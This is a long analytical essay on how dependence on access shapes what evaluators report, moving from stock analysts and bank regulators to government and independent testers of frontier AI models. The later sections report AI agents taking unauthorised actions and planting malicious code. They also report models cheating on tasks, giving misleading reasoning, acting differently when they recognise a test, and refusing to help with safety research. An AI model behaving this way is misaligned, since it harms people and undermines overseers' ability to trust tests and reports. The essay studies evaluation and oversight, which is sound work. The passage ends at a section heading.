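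The inspectorate has more leverage than the firm when customers, insurers or ministers are waiting for its verdict and would notice if the firm refused access. A bill already before the legislature strengthens its position further. The firm has more leverage if it can refuse in private, or if several bodies are competing for an invitation and it can choose the most lenient. A body that uses its access to justify its budget is also in a weak position, because a public break would embarrass it as much as the firm.

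### Stock analysts before the rule on selective disclosure

The best-measured parallel comes from analysts at brokerage firms, who forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell stocks. Company managers know more about the coming results than anyone else, and until October 2000 those in the United States had considerable freedom to tell some analysts and not others.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs that managers gave more information to analysts who praised their companies. They could not observe private phone calls, so they inferred how much managers had told each analyst from the accuracy of that analyst's earnings forecasts relative to other analysts'. They compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after roughly 20,000 recommendations made from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who upgraded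 a company improved significantly more than analysts who downgraded one.

The University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) says managers can shut out a critical analyst by barring them from meetings, canceling appointments, not returning calls or refusing to answer questions. Matsumoto pointed out that analysts who expect this treatment may decide not to publish a negative report. The study itself measures what happened to analysts who did publish one, so it shows the penalty more directly than the self-censorship.

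Ke and Yu (2006) argue in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management* that analysts help managers most by forecasting high early in the year and then slightly too low just before the earnings announcement. The low forecast helps because the share price tends to rise when earnings beat the latest forecast, and companies usually let executives sell their own shares only after the announcement.

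Ke and Yu checked for this pattern in 228,904 observations, each of one analyst covering one company for one year. The data ran from 1983 to June 2000 and included 7,871 analysts. They ranked the analysts covering each company by the accuracy of their last forecast, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who followed the pattern scored about 6.5 points higher than the rest. For a company covered by 21 analysts, about the average in the data, that is a gain of between one and two places. Analysts whose forecasts were too high all year gained no such advantage.

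Analysts who used the pattern more often were also more likely to keep their jobs. On average, 15 percent of analysts were dismissed, and a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the pattern was associated with a chance of dismissal about one percentage point lower. The difference was about 1.5 points for analysts covering companies with heavy insider selling and hard-to-predict earnings, where managers had the most to gain from friendly forecasts and analysts had the most to gain from inside information. Ke and Yu counted analysts as dismissed if they left the forecast database or moved from a large brokerage to a small one, so the count surely includes some who left for better jobs.

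Ke and Yu measured both the pattern and the accuracy from the same forecasts, so the more accurate analysts may have produced the pattern for some other reason. They found, however, that the accuracy of an analyst's first forecast did not explain the result. Analysts who used the pattern in their annual forecasts also tended to be more accurate the following year, though the evidence was too weak to confirm this for quarterly forecasts. The results also held at brokerages with no investment banking business, so the hope of winning such business from the company cannot fully explain them.

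### What the rule changed

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) took effect on 23 October 2000. A company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to a market professional, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, must now publish it at the same time. If the company does so by accident, it must publish the information promptly.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the rule partly to protect analysts' independence. Its *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) expressed concern that managers could use information as a commodity to win favour, and cited reports that companies had kept critical analysts out of calls and meetings. The episode shows that exclusion can provoke regulation. Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal, most of them individual investors who wanted it adopted. Many companies began opening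 some of their calls to the public while the SEC was considering the rule, but the SEC decided that voluntary improvement was not enough.

Some companies and securities firms warned that managers would respond by telling everyone less. The SEC narrowed the rule to reduce this risk. For example, the rule covered only senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors, and it did not penalize honest mistakes about whether a fact was important.

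Chen and Matsumoto found no statistical evidence of discrimination against critics after Regulation FD took effect. But their data covered only about 20 months under the rule, compared with seven years before it, so they were less likely to detect discrimination in the later period. Later changes are hard to credit to Regulation FD alone. Chen and Palmon's *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD* found that analysts came to treat good and bad news more evenly, but a 2003 settlement between regulators and large investment banks had also changed how analysts worked.

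Managers could still decide who got to speak on quarterly conference calls, where companies discuss their results with analysts. The answers are public, but they are most useful to the analyst who knows why the question matters. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts from after the rule. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Downgrading a company reduced an analyst's chances of asking one only if the analyst was not prestigious.

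A later revision of Cohen, Lou and Malloy's *Playing Favorites* (2013) covers US calls from 2003 to 2015. Companies took questions from about four of the ten analysts who typically followed them. An analyst's average chance of being called on was 38 percent, and it rose by about six percentage points for each step up in the analyst's recommendation on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The effect persisted among analysts following the same company in the same quarter.

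Critical analysts might simply have had fewer questions. A company can see on a screen who wants to speak, but neither the companies nor the main provider of the calls would share those lists with Cohen and colleagues. The researchers instead identified the calls that ended with an announcement that nobody was waiting to ask a question, which were between 25 and 30 percent of the total. If managers had been screening out critics on the other calls to hide bad news, worse results should have followed only those calls. Companies that had favoured friendly analysts did go on to have worse earnings surprises and lower share returns, but not after calls on which everyone had been able to speak.

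In April 2007, for instance, the packaging company Sealed Air was covered by 11 analysts but took questions only from those who rated its stock particularly highly. Three months later its results missed expectations and its shares fell 7 percent.

Excluding analysts from calls was a sign of bad news, but investors were slow to recognize it. Cohen and colleagues found that betting against such companies earned up to 1.49 percent a month, which would not have been possible if the shares had fallen immediately. Outsiders who cannot see which analysts were waiting to speak will find it hard to punish a company for excluding some of them. An excluded analyst can tell the public, as Colin Gillis did in 2013 when he told *The Seattle Times* that he had been shut out of Amazon's calls.

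Access to managers also remained valuable under the rule. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) found that brokerages that hosted investor conferences for a company produced more accurate and timely forecasts of its earnings than other brokerages, and that share prices reacted more to their analysts' changes of recommendation. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management* (2016) found that when brokerages closed, analysts whom managers had often let speak early on calls did better in the job market than their colleagues. Some of that advantage may reflect skill, since managers also have reason to call on good analysts.

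### Evidence from regulators

There is little direct evidence that regulators soften their findings to keep a firm's cooperation, and much of it comes from one institution, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. In his report, Beim criticised examiners for deferring too much to banks and described a culture in which staff were reluctant to speak up.

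Examiners may defer in this way partly because they need the cooperation of a bank's staff, who find and explain documents for them. But they may also defer to bankers they admire, or keep quiet because their own managers dislike disagreement. A finding of deference does not show which of these reasons applied.

A few years later, the New York Fed had begun to place specialist examiners inside the largest banks. It assigned Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, to Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded some of her colleagues' meetings. In January 2012, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, the Fed team questioned Goldman executives closely about a controversial deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Afterwards, one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard and said, "we don't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing these types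 of things".

The Fed examiner's remark matches the reasoning in the access calculation almost exactly, even though the Fed had legal power over Goldman. The Fed can demand a bank's records, but examiners have to know what to ask for, and this examiner feared losing information that Goldman would otherwise volunteer. Legal powers therefore reduce a regulator's dependence on goodwill but don't end it. The remark does not show that the team later softened its conclusions.

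Segarra's dispute with the New York Fed is weaker evidence of this mechanism. She recorded a meeting in which Silva, a more senior official, spent 40 minutes urging her to change her conclusions about Goldman. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her a week later, after seven months in the job. The New York Fed says the dismissal had nothing to do with her examination of Goldman. Even if it did, the reason could have been loyalty to Goldman or an honest disagreement about the evidence, rather than concern about future access.

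The measured evidence from regulators is about complaints, not access. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. Leaver tested the idea on the US utility commissions where short terms of office went with higher rents for firms, and found that commissions with longer terms also reviewed prices more often.

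If officials are gentle to protect their future access, those who expect to stay longer should be gentler, because they have more access to lose. Leaver found the opposite, which suggests that these commissioners worried more about complaints than about losing information. That would make sense if they could compel the companies to provide what a price review requires. Leaver also concludes that the data reject the usual capture hypothesis, so the study gives little support to the claim that the companies had captured their regulators. It does show that officials may avoid confrontation for reasons unrelated to the public interest.

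The analyst studies are fairly good evidence, for regulators too, that managers who can choose whom to inform tend to favour people who speak well of the company. It is far less certain how much a regulator would soften its reports in response. An analyst competes with perhaps 20 others and can lose their job for being slightly less well informed. A national regulator often has no rival, and its staff are paid whether or not a firm cooperates. The comparison is closer where several bodies want to inspect the same firm and each needs to show that it can get access.

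Mayew's finding about prestige suggests that a regulator with a strong reputation could publish criticism at less risk than a new one. But Regulation FD, which protects analysts, does not cover what companies tell government agencies, so a company that gives private information to a friendly agency has no duty under the rule to give it to a critical one.

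## What access government AI testers have had and who can end it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, known until autumn 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the most advanced AI models, often before their public release. This early access has depended on developers' consent. In September 2026 a major developer released a model without first giving UK AISI access to it, and later reports suggested that the US government had a part in the decision.

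### What the two bodies do

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up UK AISI in November 2023. It is now a directorate of the UK's science department, and its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It assesses what models can do and how people might misuse them, but it cannot block a release.

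CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

One of UK AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version finished it in six of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

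### What a public version leaves out

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so UK AISI could not have run these tests on a public product. Even when a model is public, it may refuse the requests that testers most want to try. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of this class, with added safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, a version for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

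When a model refuses a task, a tester learns little about whether it could have done it. Suppose a public version refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks, attempts five and completes three. Without the safeguards, the same model might complete as few as three or as many as 98. Testers can try to get around the safeguards, which is worth doing for its own sake, but if they fail, they may learn only that they did not find the right trick.

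Testers also need time with a model before its release. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development and that it had changed its defences because of their findings. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a review after release can still find problems, but by then the safeguards are already in use. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies.

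### Consent and legal powers

UK AISI has no legal right to access unreleased models. Developers have voluntarily let it test theirs, and any of them can stop. The European Commission can demand access to some models under the EU's AI Act.

CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests, but did not require them to hand over the models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing advanced models before release, but states that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

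The US government also has the legal power to restrict American developers' exports. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. This effectively took both models off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

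An American developer that considers refusing CAISI access to a model therefore faces a government that can cut off its foreign customers, so its consent may be less free than "voluntary" suggests. No report shows that officials threatened export controls to get a model for testing. The UK government has no comparable power over a company based in California.

### Promises and early disputes, 2023 to 2025

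In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and set no deadlines for handing over a model.

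Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given UK AISI access to models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it in June 2024, so some developers may still have been arranging access when Politico published its report.

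In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The two governments' institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year.

The next dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model, but *Time* reported that the institute had received it only after the March release.

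The Seoul commitments were too vague to settle who was right. They committed companies to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks, but not to handing over a model in advance. They also left unclear whether a model counts as released when the public can use it but the company calls it experimental. If a promise leaves such terms open, a developer can delay access without refusing it.

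### New agreements and an unpublished framework

US testing expanded in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Under the agreements, CAISI would evaluate models before release (Desmarais, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*, 2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

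Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to write the testing framework. The framework was to define which models qualified for review, and developers would submit those models up to 30 days before release. While officials were drafting it, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but gave no details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft met officials in Washington to review what Forlini's sources described as the current draft, so it is unclear whether the framework was final.

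The White House told Forlini that it had no plans to publish the framework, and it had not done so by 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Officials might have a security reason to withhold the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but that would not explain why the public cannot know which models qualify or what happens to one that does badly. Without knowing these terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed the framework or whether officials have treated two developers alike.

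### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners and Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch, although comparable US organisations had received it.

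According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That appears inconsistent with what Politico and *Time* had reported about earlier models. It does seem to be the first time Anthropic had done so since it began sharing models with the institute in 2024.

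Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the government had some say in who received the model. But Ticong notes that Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations after a government review, and UK AISI was still allowed to test it.

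The UK government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and added that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that officials privately feared a "protectionist" trend among US developers.

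In August, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Given the timing, a reader who knows how company managers treated critical stock analysts might suspect that Anthropic was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report.

No source shows that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI to punish it for its report, and several facts count against that explanation. The institute had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, yet OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in its model's behaviour had contributed to the episode. It also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had published no such report. That agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after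 months of talks. After the incident, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls. These changes might have delayed UK AISI's access, though nobody has said that they did.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called UK AISI's exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that the institute had more capacity overall than CAISI, the other tester. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a UK think tank, expected more exclusions because the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex blamed the UK's reliance on voluntary testing and called for testing to be compulsory.

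### The US request and its reported reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

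A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official said the US came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A reasonable argument for the policy is that a model that can find weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, and each additional organisation that holds the model could leak it. But UK AISI was also looking for weaknesses in the model's own safeguards, and delaying its access would delay repairs to those safeguards.

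The claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check. Only three weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That would fit the policy if US officials had already finished their own review, but the reports do not say whether they had.

How far the companies complied is also uncertain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, citing its decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 22 September, two days before the story appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) said that UK AISI would not get to test these models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported only the request.

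UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. His statement was unusually direct, since the Cabinet Office had earlier mentioned only continuing cooperation.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request for a hold, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the reports give no official reason for the change. The article takes the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the UK government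 was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

The reversal removed an obstacle to sharing models, but developers could still decline to share them, and the White House could ask for another hold.

### The accord of 29 September

After the request but before its reversal, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" means AI in this title, because Trump prefers that term.

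The accord contains four voluntary steps. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether they worked. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

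None of the steps described in published accounts of the accord gives government testers access to a model. The auditors would report to the company's own board, and the accounts mention no duty to pass the reports to CAISI or anyone else in government. Auditors might well find problems that government testers would miss, because auditors can examine a company's procedures as well as its finished models. But the government would learn of these findings only if the company chose to share them, so the accord does little to reduce the government's dependence on what developers tell it.

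Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

### The US tester moves closer to the White House

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By mid-October, presumably because of the order, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

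On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to hold back their models from UK AISI, so he could influence both the US tester and when its British counterpart saw a model.

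In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The report gives no example of an altered finding, though the centre had stopped publishing its research by August, when members of Congress began to ask why.

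CAISI was also in a weak position to resist pressure from either the White House or developers. The Commerce Department had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In November the head of its parent institute was its acting director. OpenAI, one of the developers the centre tests, apparently wanted it to be stronger, as it had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

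### More than a developer's goodwill

Whether a government tester such as UK AISI sees a model can depend on where the developer is based as well as on the developer's goodwill. A developer on good terms with the institute may still withhold a model because its own government asks it to. A reluctant developer may submit a model to its home government because that government controls its exports.

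If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only because US officials wanted it to, UK AISI knew less because of another government's policy, not because of informational capture by Anthropic. If Anthropic had its own reasons and the US request merely suited it, the case would be closer to capture, but there would still need to be evidence that some UK decision moved in the company's favour. The public record is not enough to say confidently which explanation is right.

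The threat of losing access for unrelated reasons may make a tester more candid about developers, because it has less future access to lose. In the invented example of the chemical plant, a critical report raised the chance of permanent exclusion by 0.3, an expected loss to the inspectorate of 2.7A, where A is the value of one round of access. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance before each round that a foreign government ends access permanently, whatever the reports contain. Each future round is then worth only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, times as much as the one before. All future rounds together are worth 0.72A/0.28, or about 2.6A, instead of 9A, so the expected loss from a critical report falls from 2.7A to about 0.8A.

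| Chance each round that the foreign government ends access | Value of all future rounds | Expected cost of a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0A | 2.70A |
| 10% | 4.3A | 1.28A |
| 20% | 2.6A | 0.77A |
| 50% | 0.8A | 0.25A |

A tester that may soon lose its access anyway has less to gain by being lenient with the developer. But if the foreign government pays attention to what the tester publishes, the tester has a reason to avoid embarrassing that government. For UK AISI, this could mean hesitating to report that a model US officials had already cleared was unsafe. There is no evidence that it has done so.

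## How the conditions of access affect what AI testers find and publish

A developer that agrees to outside testing still controls many of the conditions. It chooses which version of a model testers receive and how long they have it before release, and it can limit what they see of the model's training or what they publish. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, describes these conditions in unusual detail in its reports. It needs developers' consent to see unreleased models, as the government bodies UK AISI and CAISI do.

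### Which version testers receive

Pre-release testers often get a model that is not quite finished. In a collaboration with Anthropic, UK AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

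The testers' finding about refusals in Opus 4.5 would have been too harsh on the released model if Anthropic had trained the refusals out before release, and too favourable if later training had introduced a new fault. Testers can check for such changes only by repeating their tests on the final version, which may not exist until days before release.

Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so testers who only get access shortly before release can miss risks that arise earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

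### How long testers have

In late January 2026, less than two weeks before it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave early versions to Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't think it was being tested. Better experiments would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

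Time also limits how often testers can repeat a test, which matters for behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of July 2026. If that is the true rate and each run is independent, a tester with time for only five runs would have a 31 percent chance, or (34/43)⁵, of missing the behaviour entirely. The table gives the same calculation for rarer behaviour.

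| Number of runs | Chance of missing behaviour that occurs in 9 of 43 runs | In 1 of 50 | In 1 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 98% |
| 43 | less than 0.1% | 42% | 92% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% | 13% | 82% |

A tester with enough computers can do many runs at once, but people still have to interpret the results. UK AISI disclosed the July incident within about a week of finding it but did not publish an explanation of the model's conduct until 23 October. The 30 days the US framework allows for pre-release testing would have been enough to notice this behaviour but not to finish investigating it.

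Evaluators can also face a deadline when they investigate a past incident. Before the UK AISI incident, Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during four tests that an evaluation partner had set up wrongly. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others of similar or greater severity. It then agreed to let METR investigate, with wide access and staff free to share confidential information, but only for eight weeks unless both sides agree to an extension. That is long by the standards of pre-release testing, but an investigator who finds a new lead in the seventh week will need Anthropic's consent to pursue it much further.

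### Whether testers can switch off the safeguards

A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be capable of it, so UK AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. The institute gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). Neither Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the form the institute tested (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

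Access conditions can also lead testers to overstate what an ordinary customer could do with a model, if they test it only without safeguards. Such a test also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. Testers need versions with and without safeguards to assess both. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a version without safeguards.

Even with the safeguards off, a model can perform badly if testers set it up poorly. They run it inside a "harness", software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI warns that a standard harness can understate a model's abilities if it lacks features that help with the task, and gives GPT-5.5's results on the company's own hacking tests as an example. Developers usually know best which features matter. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made the measurements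 more accurate, but METR had to rely on the company to include everything important. A developer that wanted its model to look weaker could leave testers to work out the set-up themselves.

### What testers can see of reasoning and training

In early 2024 most outside testers could only send questions to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little and recommended access to a model's internal workings, which lets auditors try stronger attacks, retrain the model and study how it produces its answers. They also recommended showing auditors documents about training, data and the company's own tests, to help them decide what to look for.

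Testers have since received some of this access, and it has changed their results. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 2025 OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

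Cheating by a model can greatly change a measurement of its abilities. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A tester who saw only the final answers and missed the cheating might have reported the highest one.

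A model's written reasoning can be misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A tester that believed the written reasoning might have excused the behaviour as a misunderstanding.

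Besides reading a model's written reasoning, developers can examine or alter the activity inside it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that the model sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test. An outsider who can only ask the model questions cannot run this experiment, so it supports Casper and colleagues' argument more directly than any evidence available when they wrote.

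Testers often rely on the developer's word for information about training. For the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and METR found that the answers increased its confidence in its results. The answers may well have been accurate, but they were soft information to METR, which could not verify most of them. METR relied on the same kind of trust when it later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's overt misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would presumably notice worse. But METR also warned that future models might behave better in tests only because they had learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out.

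### Whose staff explain the evidence

Outside evaluators often start from the developer's own analysis. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which its staff assess the dangers of its models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. If METR simply endorsed these reports, this would resemble soft capture.

METR (2026) found that the Risk Report of February 2026 did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also published its original review next to an updated one, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic proposed corrections.

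Anthropic's next Risk Report was less precise in its public version than in its private one. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.3, because Anthropic gave a range where it could have given a number.

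In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It reached the second conclusion with access to the private version of the risk report and extensive other data.

Testers with their own evidence depend less on the developer's interpretation. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested in the recreated July scenario. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise a test. A developer with new models to sell would naturally prefer the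 first. UK AISI could argue for the second because it had run its own experiments, in which newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

### Who approves publication

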